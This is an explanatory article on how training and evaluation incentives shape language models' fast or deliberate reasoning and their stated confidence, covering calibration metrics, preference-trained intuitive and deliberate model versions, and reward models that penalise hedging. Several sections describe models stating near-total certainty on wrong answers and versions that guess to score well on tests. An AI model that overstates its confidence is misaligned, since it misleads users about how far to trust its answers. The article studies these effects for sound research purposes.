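# How incentives for fast, deliberate or consistent answers shape the reasoning and confidence of language models

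## What counts as fast, deliberate, coherent and calibrated

A large language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from a large body of text and answers questions by producing one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. How a model reasons and how sure it sounds depend partly on what its developers rewarded during training, what they measured when choosing a version to release, and which settings the finished product uses. Each of these is an incentive only in the sense that it makes some kinds of reply more common than others, which doesn't require the model to want anything.

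Some incentives favour short replies and others favour long ones. Others favour a model that gives the same answer every time, sounds certain, or is right when it claims to be certain. Language models very often have some of these properties without the others. The properties are easy to confuse because they often occur together in careful human experts.

### Fast and deliberate answers

Seconds are a poor measure of whether a model answered fast, since they depend on the hardware. Tokens are better. Each one costs a full pass through the network, as Roitman (2026) explains in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, so a reply of T tokens takes T passes, and every pass takes in all the text so far. In symbols, the probability of a reply y to a prompt x is a product over its tokens:

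p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Writing text before the answer lets a language model do more computation and gives later passes intermediate results to use. An answer is fast if little or no written reasoning comes before it, and deliberate if it follows written reasoning that may check, compare or revise.

A well-known puzzle shows the difference between a fast and a deliberate answer. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The intuitive price for the ball is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right price is 5 cents. A model that must answer immediately can't write out that check first, though the puzzle is famous enough that the model may give the right answer from memory.

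Length alone doesn't make an answer deliberate. Reasoning models, which developers train to write at length before answering, also differ from other models in what they write. The habits that matter are exploring alternatives, verifying an answer and backtracking, which *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) calls "slow thinking". A thousand tokens that only restate the question contain none of these. Some models can answer with or without slow thinking. Alibaba's Qwen3 models, for example, have a non-thinking mode that starts the reply with an empty block where the slow thinking would otherwise go.

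### System 1 and System 2

The distinction between fast and slow thinking comes from psychology. In the 1970s Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans studied a card puzzle in which people kept failing to apply logical rules that they could state when asked. They proposed that a quick, automatic process often made the choice and a slower one then supplied the reasons. Similarly, the reasoning a model prints before an answer may not be what produced the answer. Keith Stanovich introduced the labels System 1 and System 2 in 1999, and Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made them famous. Kahneman defines System 1 as working quickly and automatically with no feeling of control, and System 2 as directing attention to mental work that takes effort. *Old Wine in a New Bottle* collects these definitions alongside other dual-process vocabularies.

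AI researchers have borrowed the labels System 1 and System 2 but use them in different ways. In *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025), a System 1 model answers without showing any steps, and a System 2 model writes its reasoning first. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) applies the labels to two settings of a single model, where reasoning effort at "none" resembles System 1 and at "high" resembles System 2. Roitman, who offers the terms only as an analogy, puts every language model that generates text token by token under System 2 and keeps System 1 for specialised models that output a decision in one pass or a few. A chatbot's one-word reply is therefore System 1 in the first two usages and System 2 in Roitman's.

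Psychologists disagree about whether thinking divides into two systems. Keren and Schul (2009), in *Two Is Not Always Better Than One*, concluded that two-system models offered little scientific advance and asked for stricter definitions and tests. Their main argument is that the features said to mark each system, such as speed, effort and awareness, do not always go together. A person can decide in a second with full attention, or brood for an hour without meaning to. Bellini-Leite (2022), in *Dual Process Theory*, calculates that six two-way features (fast or slow, conscious or unconscious, and so on) allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations, of which a strict two-system theory permits only two. A single process with any of the other 62 would refute that theory.

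Defenders of dual-process theories have conceded much of this. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, agree that the features don't always occur together, and by then both had stopped using the labels System 1 and System 2. But they object that almost no one's theory requires all the features to coincide, so refuting that claim refutes a straw man. They define Type 2 thinking more narrowly, as thinking that needs working memory (the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about) and supports reasoning about hypothetical situations. Type 1 thinking doesn't need working memory. Speed only correlates with the type of thinking, and they list inferring Type 1 thinking from a quick response as a fallacy. They also reject the idea that errors always come from Type 1 thinking and that Type 2 thinking is always correct.

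This objection is stronger for language models than for people, because the same network computes every token of both fast and deliberate answers, and there is no agreed measure of its effort or awareness. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) treats deliberation as a learned habit of generating a long chain of thought, without a separate System 2, and notes that longer chains sometimes make performance worse. Evans and Stanovich also distinguish types of thinking from modes, which are styles that vary along a continuum. An effort setting that runs from none to high looks much more like a mode than a type. It is therefore safest to read "fast" and "deliberate" as describing the text a model writes, without assuming anything about its inner workings.

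### Three kinds of coherence

People call a model coherent or consistent for at least three reasons.

Agreement is how often a model gives the same answer when someone samples the same question several times. Answers can differ between runs because sampling involves chance. If a model says an email is spam on 70 of 100 runs, its agreement on "spam" is 70%, and a developer can use that figure as an estimate of confidence. Roitman calculates that, in the worst case, it takes 97 samples to estimate the underlying rate to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, and 385 to get within 5. Agreement measures how consistent the model is, not whether it is right. A model that answers "Sydney" all ten times it is asked for the capital of Australia has perfect agreement, though the capital is Canberra.

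A single chain of reasoning is free of contradictions if no step contradicts another. Such a chain can still reach a false conclusion. For example, "A country's largest city is its capital; Sydney is Australia's largest city; so Sydney is the capital" is logically valid, but its first premise and its conclusion are false. A chain can also contradict itself and still reach the correct answer, Canberra.

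Coherence can also mean that a model's confidences fit together. If only one answer to a question can be right, the probabilities a model assigns to different answers should add up to no more than 1. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tests this by sampling several replies, each with a stated confidence, averaging the confidence for each distinct answer, and adding up the averages. Suppose the question is what the capital of Australia is. A model that gives Sydney 80% in one reply and Canberra 70% in another has a total of 1.5 and fails. One that gives Sydney 90% and Canberra 10% has a total of 1 and passes, even though it is very confident in the wrong answer. The test can also miss overconfidence when the replies agree. A model that answers "Sydney" every time has only one average to add, so its total can never exceed 1, however overconfident it is.

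None of the three implies truth, because each compares a model's output only with more of its output. A model that was always right on questions with one answer would have to agree with itself, so disagreement on those questions is a sign that something is wrong. Agreement doesn't guarantee that the answers are right, and how closely it tracks accuracy depends on the model and the questions, so it has to be checked against known answers.

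### Calibration and its measures

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The confidence is often stated confidence, a number the model writes next to its answer, but it can also come from agreement among repeated answers or from the probabilities the network assigns to tokens.

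Suppose a model answers ten questions, states 90% confidence each time, and gets six right. Three measures describe different aspects of this result.

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by confidence, then averages the gap between average confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighting each gap by the size of its group. The best possible ECE is zero. If all the answers fall in one group, with an average confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.60, ECE is |0.90 − 0.60| = 0.30.

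The Brier score is the squared difference between each answer's confidence and its outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), averaged over all answers. Lower is better. The six right answers contribute (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 each and the four wrong ones 0.9² = 0.81 each, so the score is (0.06 + 3.24) / 10 = 0.33.

AUROC is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting half. If six right and four wrong answers all have the same confidence, all 24 right-wrong pairs are ties and AUROC is 0.5, which means that confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

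If the model gives the same ten answers but states 60% confidence each time, ECE drops to 0 and the Brier score to (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24, while AUROC stays at 0.5. The stated confidence now matches the model's average accuracy, but it still doesn't help anyone tell which four answers to distrust. The last case for comparison has 80% confidence on the six right answers and 30% on the four wrong ones.

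| Stated confidence on ten answers, six of them right | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every answer | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 60% on every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 80% on the right answers, 30% on the wrong ones | 0.24 | 0.06 | 1 |

By ECE alone, the last model is much worse than the one that gives 60% confidence to every answer, although it is obviously more useful. *JUCAL* (2026) makes the same point with a modification it calls "absurd". Replacing the top probability on every item with the model's overall accuracy reduces ECE to zero but removes all information about individual items. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) found milder versions in practice, where methods achieved a lower ECE by lowering confidence on all questions alike, without getting better at separating right answers from wrong. AUROC has the opposite weakness because it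 depends only on the order of the confidences. Halving every confidence in the last row leaves AUROC at 1. The Brier score responds to both faults but doesn't show which one is responsible.

ECE can also improve when a model's accuracy rises but its stated confidence stays the same. If a model reports 100% confidence in every answer, its ECE is 1 minus its accuracy, so any training that raises accuracy lowers ECE. The Brier score has a similar problem. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows that for a model which always states the same confidence q and has accuracy a, the score is q² + a(1 − 2q). With q fixed at 0.9, raising accuracy from 0.6 to 0.8 lowers the Brier score from 0.33 to 0.17 and ECE from 0.30 to 0.10. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence can produce a deceptively low ECE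 when accuracy is high.

This happens in real training runs. Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and rewarded only correct answers. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37, and AUROC slipped from 0.54 to 0.50. The final ECE equals 1 minus the accuracy, and the Brier score was also 0.37, as we would expect from a model that states near-total certainty on almost every question. The starting model's reported figures imply an average confidence of at most about 93%, so ECE seems to have improved even though the model became more confident. On six other datasets, where accuracy barely moved, ECE worsened from 0.40 to 0.46. ECE is hard to interpret without accuracy, and AUROC should be reported with them.

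### Where incentives act

In preference training, people or another model compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers often train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Other methods train the language model on the pairs directly. Both approaches reinforce whatever qualities the judges prefer, whether or not replies with those qualities are more likely to be correct.

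Reinforcement learning on checkable answers uses an answer key instead of judges. The usual correctness reward is 1 if the final answer matches the key and 0 otherwise. Damani and colleagues point out that this gives a lucky guess the same reward as a well-founded answer, and "I don't know" the same reward as a confident error. The reward has no term for stated confidence, but a developer can add one, such as a proper scoring rule, whose expected reward is highest when the stated probability is the true one.

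Models are often trained on such rewards with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Damani and colleagues used in a modified form. The model writes a group of replies to each question, and the training program scores each reply and subtracts the group's mean score. If two of eight replies are right, the mean is 0.25, so the right replies get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. (The original version also divides by the group's standard deviation, which here gives about +1.73 and −0.58.) The program then adjusts the network to make the tokens of above-average replies more probable and those of below-average replies less probable. If all eight replies are right or all eight are wrong, every difference is zero and the reward doesn't change the network. Every token in a reply shares the same score, so useful rechecking and baseless claims of certainty both become more probable when they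 appear in right answers.

After training, developers use tests to choose between candidate versions, and buyers use them to choose between products. A test that counts only right answers favours a version that guesses over one that declines to answer. Testing doesn't change a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), but it influences which weights reach the public, and a developer who expects the test will train the model to do well on it.

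Product settings take effect last, after training. Developers can set the reasoning effort of current models anywhere from none to high, and a company can choose the setting for its users. Extra tokens cost money and make users wait, so developers and companies always have a reason to keep the setting low, even for questions where a few hundred more tokens would have changed the answer.

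## Training the same model to prefer intuitive or deliberate answers

The bat-and-ball puzzle comes from the cognitive reflection test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005. Each of the test's short problems has a wrong answer that comes easily to mind and a right answer that takes some thought. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, gave 150 new problems of this type to OpenAI models from GPT-1 to GPT-4, because the published ones were probably in the models' training data. In one problem, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The intuitive answer for the camera's price is 40 cents, but the correct answer is 20 cents.

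A late version of GPT-3 (davinci-003) gave the tempting answer to 80% of the problems and the right one to 5%. People gave the tempting answer to 55% and the right one to 38%. When the researchers told davinci-003 to use algebra, it wrote out its reasoning every time and gave the tempting answer to only 29%. Right answers rose only to 28%, because other mistakes went up from 15% to 43%. GPT-4 usually wrote out its reasoning without being told to, and it solved about 95%. When told to give the shortest possible answer, it still solved 88% without written reasoning.

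A model's preference for one kind of answer can also change before training uses any rewards. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) followed two open models through pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. The larger model, OLMo3-32B, alternated between tempting and correct answers. The smaller OLMo3-7B mostly kept giving the tempting answer on two of the puzzles, including bat-and-ball.

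The studies above observed whether models gave intuitive or deliberate answers. In *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, Ziabari and colleagues (2025) instead trained copies of the same model to prefer one kind or the other, then compared the copies' accuracy and how sure they sounded.

### Two thousand pairs of answers

Ziabari and colleagues began with ten mental shortcuts and biases from psychology, such as anchoring (relying too heavily on the first information received), optimism and overconfidence. An expert wrote one example question for each, with an intuitive answer that follows the shortcut and a deliberate answer that corrects for it. The researchers then prompted a language model to expand these examples into 2,000 questions.

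In the overconfidence example, the question is whether you think you will succeed in your new job. The intuitive answer is "I will definitely succeed here." The deliberate answer is that success will take effort and some adapting. Neither answer is factually right or wrong, and none of the ten examples involves arithmetic. The two answers differ in certainty as well as care, so a model trained to prefer the deliberate one is directly trained to sound less sure.

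In the published table of examples, the same question about a seafood restaurant, with the same two answers, appears under three of the ten categories. One of them is the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a task will take, and the question doesn't illustrate it. This may only be a mistake in the table, but it's a reason not to rely heavily on the categories.

Deliberate answers tend to be longer, and a model trained to prefer them might learn only to write more. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-4o adjust the lengths whenever the two answers differed by more than 15 tokens. After this, the intuitive answers averaged 82.19 tokens and the deliberate ones 83.93.

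### How the preference training works

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is one of the preference-training methods that need no reward model. For each question x it takes a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, and minimises this loss:

loss = −log σ( β · [ log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) ] )

Here π is the probability the model in training gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the original model. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more probable, relative to the rejected one, than it was originally.

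At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, the difference between the logarithms becomes log 2 − log ½ = 1.386. Ziabari and colleagues set β to 0.01 for Llama, which shrinks this to 0.014 and lowers the loss only to 0.686. Training therefore keeps pushing the two probabilities apart almost as strongly as before, so a small β lets the model move far from where it started.

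Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) does not use the frozen copy. It compares the two answers' average log-probability per token and trains the model to put the preferred answer ahead by a set margin. With the settings for Llama, the preferred answer reaches that margin when its typical token is about 1.7 times as probable as the rejected answer's (e^0.55 ≈ 1.73). Averaging over tokens also gives some further protection against a bias towards longer answers.

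The researchers trained an intuitive version of each model by marking the intuitive answer in every pair as preferred, and a deliberate version by swapping the marks. Both versions learned from the same questions and answers. The researchers did this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, using DPO and SimPO on each. Neither method's loss depends on whether an answer is true. For Llama, they also trained versions on seven mixtures, in which the deliberate answer was preferred in 12.5% to 87.5% of the pairs.

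### Gains in arithmetic, losses in common sense

All versions then took ten standard tests in two steps. A model first wrote a free response to the question. It then received the question again, along with that response and an opening such as "Therefore, the answer (Yes or No) is", and supplied the final answer. Even the intuitive versions had a chance to write something before they committed. These are the scores for Llama after DPO, in percent:

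| Test | Type | Deliberate version | Original model | Intuitive version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingleEq | arithmetic | 94.37 | 90.72 | 77.24 |
| AddSub | arithmetic | 89.87 | 82.47 | 80.76 |
| SVAMP | arithmetic | 85.40 | 80.50 | 78.00 |
| GSM8K | arithmetic | 79.37 | 78.49 | 77.01 |
| AQuA | arithmetic | 49.21 | 48.82 | 46.46 |
| MultiArith | arithmetic | 98.67 | 97.67 | 98.50 |
| Last letters | symbolic | 86.20 | 84.00 | 83.80 |
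| Coin flip | symbolic | 93.80 | 94.20 | 93.40 |
| CommonsenseQA | common sense | 71.42 | 71.42 | 72.81 |
| StrategyQA | common sense | 60.87 | 67.55 | 68.21 |

The deliberate version beat the intuitive one on all six arithmetic tests, even though the training examples were about job prospects and restaurants, not arithmetic. The intuitive version did better on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that depend on several unstated facts.

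The deliberate and intuitive versions differ most in arithmetic on SingleEq and most in common sense on StrategyQA, and both gaps come mostly from one version getting worse than the original model. On SingleEq, deliberate training added 3.65 points and intuitive training removed 13.48. On StrategyQA, intuitive training added 0.66 points and deliberate training removed 6.68. The popular summary that intuitive models are "better at common sense" is accurate only in comparison with the deliberate version. Compared with the original model, the largest gain from intuitive training on either commonsense test was 1.39 points on CommonsenseQA, or 17 more right answers out of 1,221. The sampling error of a single score on a test of that size is about 1.3 points.

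The Mistral results cast further doubt on the gain, because one of the reported figures must be wrong. Ziabari and colleagues list a 1.14-point improvement on CommonsenseQA for the intuitive DPO version, but their scores show a small drop, from 67.65 for the original model to 67.40.

The training method also mattered a good deal. With SimPO instead of DPO, the intuitive Llama scored 87.40 on SingleEq, a loss of 3.32 points rather than 13.48. The deliberate Llama trained with SimPO scored 67.38 on StrategyQA, almost level with the original. The most quoted differences therefore come partly from DPO, or from the settings the researchers chose for it.

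Ziabari and colleagues attribute the commonsense results to the tasks, which they think favour quick judgement. Another possible explanation is the yes-or-no format, which requires a definite answer. The deliberate version had learned to prefer answers that weigh one consideration against another, and a model that writes "it depends" may then complete the final line badly even if it can state the relevant facts. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives independent evidence that deliberation can be wasted on easy questions. It found that reasoning models wrote far more than simple questions needed and still got too many of them wrong.

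The seven mixtures scored between the two extremes, with arithmetic and symbolic scores rising steadily and commonsense scores declining as the share of deliberate preferences rose. Preference training would probably produce a gradual change in any case, because pairs that favour opposite styles push the model in opposite directions and partly cancel. A 75–25 mixture should therefore have roughly half the net push of a pure set. This makes the trend weak support for psychologists such as Kruglanski and Gigerenzer, who, as Roitman recounts, proposed that intuitive and deliberative judgements both follow rules and differ only in how accessible and complex the rules are. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* provides better evidence that the style is adjustable, identifying a direction in a model's internal activity that governs its shifts between slow and fast thinking.

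### A manner of answering, not speed

Since the paired answers had the same length, the training rewarded a manner of answering and gave no advantage to short replies. *Thinker* (2025), by contrast, describes a method that rewards speed. The model first answers within a small token budget and receives a reward for that answer alone. It then checks the answer and, if necessary, works on it at greater length, with separate rewards for each step.

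In the second step of the tests, the deliberate versions wrote more than the intuitive ones, which Ziabari and colleagues attribute to the deliberate versions elaborating on their first response. Some of the advantage in arithmetic could therefore come from the extra computation that more tokens allow, and some from the content of those tokens. Capping both versions at the same number of tokens during the tests would have helped to separate the two effects.

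### More signs of doubt

The researchers also compared how sure the two Llama versions seemed, in three ways.

They first averaged the probability that each version gave to the tokens it wrote. The deliberate version's average was lower on arithmetic, symbolic and commonsense tests. This is the broadest of the three results but the hardest to interpret, because a token's probability depends on wording. If a sentence could open equally well with "So" or "Therefore", each word gets a lower probability, even though the choice doesn't affect whether the answer is right.

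They then counted hedge words such as "might" and "possibly". The deliberate version used more of them in arithmetic and commonsense answers. Some increase is to be expected from training on pairs like the one about the new job, but the increase in arithmetic is more surprising.

The last measure was early commitment. Another model, Phi-4, read the first 1, 3, 6, 9, 12 or 15 sentences of each response and judged whether they gave a definitive answer. On commonsense questions, the intuitive version committed more often, clearly so from the third sentence on. The symbolic tests showed no reliable difference. In arithmetic, the deliberate version committed more often at five of the six cut-offs, the opposite of the expected pattern. However, only two of those five differences were statistically significant, and one or two chance results are likely among 18 comparisons. Phi-4 was also told to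 count any answer that explored several perspectives as not definitive, so the measure partly detects the deliberate style itself rather than a separate sign of doubt.

None of the three measures compares confidence with correctness, so the study doesn't measure calibration. A less confident deliberate version could be either better or worse calibrated than the intuitive one. On StrategyQA, the intuitive version was right on about 68% of questions and the deliberate version on 61%. If their average confidence were 90% and 75%, the gaps between confidence and accuracy would be 22 and 14 points, and the deliberate version would be better calibrated. If the averages were 70% and 50%, the gaps would be 2 and 11 points, and the deliberate version would be worse calibrated.

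Ziabari and colleagues also combined the two versions according to entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Without any more training, the combination did better on nearly all the tests. This suggests that the token probabilities carry some information useful for combining the models, but it doesn't show whether they are well calibrated. The study didn't measure calibration, though doing so isn't hard. *General Decision Models* (2026), for instance, reports calibration error and Brier scores alongside accuracy on CommonsenseQA.

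### Evidence from newer models

Later research has studied the question in other ways, but has not repeated the paired training on newer models. The most extensive comparison, *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), collected 92,125 questions with fixed options, such as whether a message is phishing or whether a patch fixes a bug, and recorded the probability each model gave to every option. Its "System-1 models" are the single-pass kind that Roitman describes, not text-writing models like Ziabari's intuitive versions.

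Chen and colleagues also ran four open models with different limits on written reasoning. Very small limits could do harm. DiffusionGemma's accuracy fell from 69.7% with no reasoning to 56.3% with at most 128 tokens of it. Larger limits raised accuracy for all four. But for Qwen3.8-27B, the probabilities got worse as the answers got better:

| Version | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no written reasoning | 70.2% | 0.391 |
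| Qwen3.8-27B, up to 2,048 reasoning tokens | 75.6% | 0.430 |
| Decision-2.0-Vega-27B, single pass | 73.0% | 0.343 |

These Brier scores sum the squared errors over all the options, so they range from 0 to 2. Qwen's average confidence in its chosen option rose from 81.4% to 97.4%, and the gap between its confidence and accuracy grew from about 11 to about 22 percentage points.

This result is compatible with that of Ziabari and colleagues, whose deliberate models showed more uncertainty, because they measured the probability of words during the reasoning, while Chen and colleagues measured the probability of an option after it. A deliberate model can hedge throughout its reasoning and still put almost all its probability on one answer, because once it has written several hundred tokens that end in favour of option B, "B" is by far the most likely next token.

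The closest example in this newer work of training one model towards a fast answer is Decision-2.0-Vega-27B, a further-trained version of Qwen3.8-27B shown in the last row of the table. It is less accurate than Qwen is when it reasons at length, but its Brier score is clearly better. However, the model is designed to return probabilities, which may explain the improvement more than its speed does.

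A model that reasons can still give good probabilities. Claude Opus 5.5, whose reasoning can't be turned off, had both the highest accuracy in the comparison (81.1%) and the best Brier score (0.232). Chen and colleagues asked it to state its probabilities in writing and did not derive them from its token probabilities. Other experiments that used stated confidence have also found better calibration after long reasoning.

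## Reward models that favour confident wording

Ziabari and colleagues chose in advance which style of answer their models would learn to prefer. Ordinary preference training leaves that choice to raters, who may favour confident wording without meaning to. Even a slight preference for it can remove most hedges from the model's answers.

### From a slight preference to a missing hedge

Suppose a model can answer a question about Australia's capital with either "It's Canberra" or "I'm not sure, but I think it's Canberra". Both answers are right, but raters who see many pairs like this pick the unhedged one 55% of the time.

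The reward model gives each reply to a prompt x a single score R, and training on those choices adjusts the scores to minimise this loss:

loss = −log σ( R(x, chosen reply) − R(x, rejected reply) )

The reward model predicts the chance that a rater picks the first reply by applying σ to the first reply's score minus the second's. It predicts a 55–45 split in favour of the plain reply when it scores that reply log(55/45) = 0.20 points higher.

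The language model then trains on these scores, often with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO resembles GRPO, but compares each reply's reward with a learned estimate of the expected reward instead of a group average. Plain replies score slightly above the estimate and hedged ones slightly below, so each round of training makes hedging a little rarer. The reward model doesn't change during this stage, so the reward gap between plain and hedged replies stays at 0.20 however rare hedges become.

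A penalty for drifting away from the original model eventually stops the process. If β is the weight of that penalty, training settles at:

odds of a plain reply = original odds × e^(reward gap / β)

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used a starting weight of 0.05 for a Mistral model, which gives e^(0.20/0.05) ≈ 55. A model that originally hedged half its replies would end up hedging about 1 in 56. With the weight of 0.01 used for a Llama model, hedges would almost disappear, though real training usually stops before that point.

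Losing hedges does the most harm when the answer is wrong. Suppose the original model hedged 70% of its wrong answers and 30% of its right ones, and the reward gap is 0.20 for both. After training with β = 0.05, it hedges about 4% of its wrong answers and fewer than 1% of its right ones. A hedge is still a sign that the answer may be wrong, but about 96% of wrong answers now have no hedge.

### A bias against doubt

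In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) traced overconfident wording in models from 2023 back through the stages of training. They put multiple-choice questions to nine models, mostly with instructions to express certainty or explain the reasoning. About 20% of the replies contained a strengthener, such as "I'm certain", and 14% contained a hedge. Only 53% of the answers with strengtheners were right. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, versions from before reinforcement learning on human preferences hedged more often than they used strengtheners, and the versions after it did the reverse.

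The researchers then used a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, to score short replies to questions about capital cities. Separately, they showed 25 people the openings of such replies and asked each person whether they would rely on the answer or look it up.

| Wording | Example | Average reward | People who relied on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | "It's …" | 4.03 | 86% |
| Strengthened | "I'm certain it's …" | 0.82 | 89% |
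| Hedged | "I'm not sure, maybe it's …" | −1.86 | 10% |

Strengthened replies scored far below plain ones, so this reward model did not generally favour expressions of certainty. The preference data used to train it showed a similar pattern. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, and strengtheners in 2.95% of rejected texts and 2.72% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, hedged texts won 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than strengthened ones. Zhou and colleagues concluded that raters were biased against uncertainty but not in favour of certainty.

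A remedy has to increase the reward for justified hedges. Raters weren't rewarding phrases such as "I'm certain", and filtering those phrases out of the preferred replies would leave more plain statements, which people relied on almost as often as strengthened ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding more expressions of uncertainty to the preference data and training raters to notice their own bias. They warn that simply swapping the labels on existing pairs could introduce new biases.

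The evidence that raters are biased against hedging is limited because the counts don't control for correctness. In the test of nine models, hedged answers were right only 32% of the time. If the hedged answers in the preference data were also worse, raters had good reason to reject them more often.

The raters' preference was also small, far smaller than the reward model's. By the formula above, the reward model's gap of 5.89 points between plain and hedged replies predicts that raters would pick the plain one 99.7% of the time. The reward model may have exaggerated the preference it learned, or the short, formulaic test replies may have widened the gap. Preference training is unlikely to be the only cause of overconfident wording. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) finds that expressions of certainty and doubt vary across the domains of the training text, and argues that this variation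 also shapes how models word their uncertainty.

### The same reply with a different confidence score

Leng and colleagues kept each reply fixed and changed only its stated confidence. They used RewardBench, a test set that pairs a better reply with a worse one for each prompt. They attached a line such as "Confidence: 8" to each reply, drawing a random whole number from 0 to 3 for low confidence or from 7 to 10 for high. They also added an instruction explaining the scale.

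The reward models consistently scored the same reply higher when this line expressed high confidence, even if the reply was the worse one of its pair. When the better reply had low confidence and the worse one had high confidence, the reward models picked the worse one much more often than without the confidence scores. Leaving out the instruction about the scale weakened the bias but did not remove it.

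Preference datasets rarely contain numerical confidence scores, so raters can't have directly taught reward models to favour high ones. The models probably learned this preference from the wording of ordinary replies.

The researchers also compared two public models, one trained with PPO and one with DPO, with their versions from before preference training. On CommonsenseQA, the earlier versions' stated confidence ranged over much of the scale, while the later versions mostly gave scores near the top. The other five test sets showed the same shift.

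### Two ways to correct the reward

The first correction, PPO-M, retrains the reward model before PPO begins. Each training example contains a better and a worse reply, each with both high and low confidence. The loss has one term for each reply:

loss = −log σ( R(better, high) − R(better, low) ) − log σ( R(worse, low) − R(worse, high) )

Suppose the reward model gives the worse reply a score of 2 when it expresses high confidence and 1 when it expresses low confidence. The second term of the loss is then −log σ(−1) = 1.31. Reversing the scores reduces it to 0.31, so training pushes the reward model to favour low confidence on worse replies. The method needs no answer key, but it treats the reply raters preferred as the one that deserves confidence.

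The second correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence line, scores the bare reply and compares that score, r, with a running average, m. With the stated confidence s rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the reward becomes:

reward = r + 2 · (r − m) · (s − 0.5)

If the average score is 1, a reply that scores 3 gets a reward of 4.6 with a confidence of 0.9 and 1.4 with a confidence of 0.1. A reply that scores 0 gets −0.8 at the higher confidence and 0.8 at the lower. High confidence therefore increases the reward only for replies that score above average.

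These are the results for Llama-3-8B on CommonsenseQA, when the model answered without written reasoning:

| Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.59 |
| PPO without requests for confidence | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.58 |
| PPO with requests for confidence, no correction | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.51 |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.56 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.58 |

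Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO makes calibration worse, but it lowered ECE on four of the six test sets, including this one, probably because accuracy rose on all four. The third row is the fairest baseline because that version was also asked for its confidence during training, but with the uncorrected reward model. Its ECE is almost exactly 1 minus its accuracy, which suggests that it rated its confidence 10 out of 10 for nearly every answer.

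Compared with that baseline, PPO-M cut ECE by almost half and PPO-C by about four-fifths, with little change in accuracy. However, AUROC only returned to about its level before PPO. The corrections mainly brought average confidence closer to average accuracy and did little to help separate wrong answers from correct ones.

Neither correction came close to fixing overconfidence on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Without written reasoning, the corrected models got only 10% to 12% right, and ECE was still 0.84 with PPO-M and 0.80 with PPO-C. These figures are consistent with the models stating more than 90% confidence on average.

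PPO-C's formula is also flawed because the reward changes linearly with stated confidence. Whenever a reply is likely to score even slightly above average, a confidence of 10 therefore earns the highest reward. Proper scoring rules avoid this problem. The trained model hadn't reached that extreme on CommonsenseQA, where its average confidence was between 72% and 82%.

### Reward models in 2026

The bias persists in newer reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four recent models and the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had used. They measured how often each model scored a right answer above a wrong one, with and without "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the right answer.

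The hedge lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average, and by 22.6 to 30.6 points for the four recent reward models. The OpenAssistant model lost 9.4 points, but its accuracy was already near chance, so its smaller loss doesn't mean the bias has grown since.

One of the recent models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. On MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, it scored a hedged right answer above a plain wrong one only 46.3% of the time. When both answers were wrong, it scored the hedged one higher 2.4% of the time. Five reward models were tested on four datasets, and in 19 of the 20 combinations the plain wrong answer usually scored higher than the hedged wrong one.

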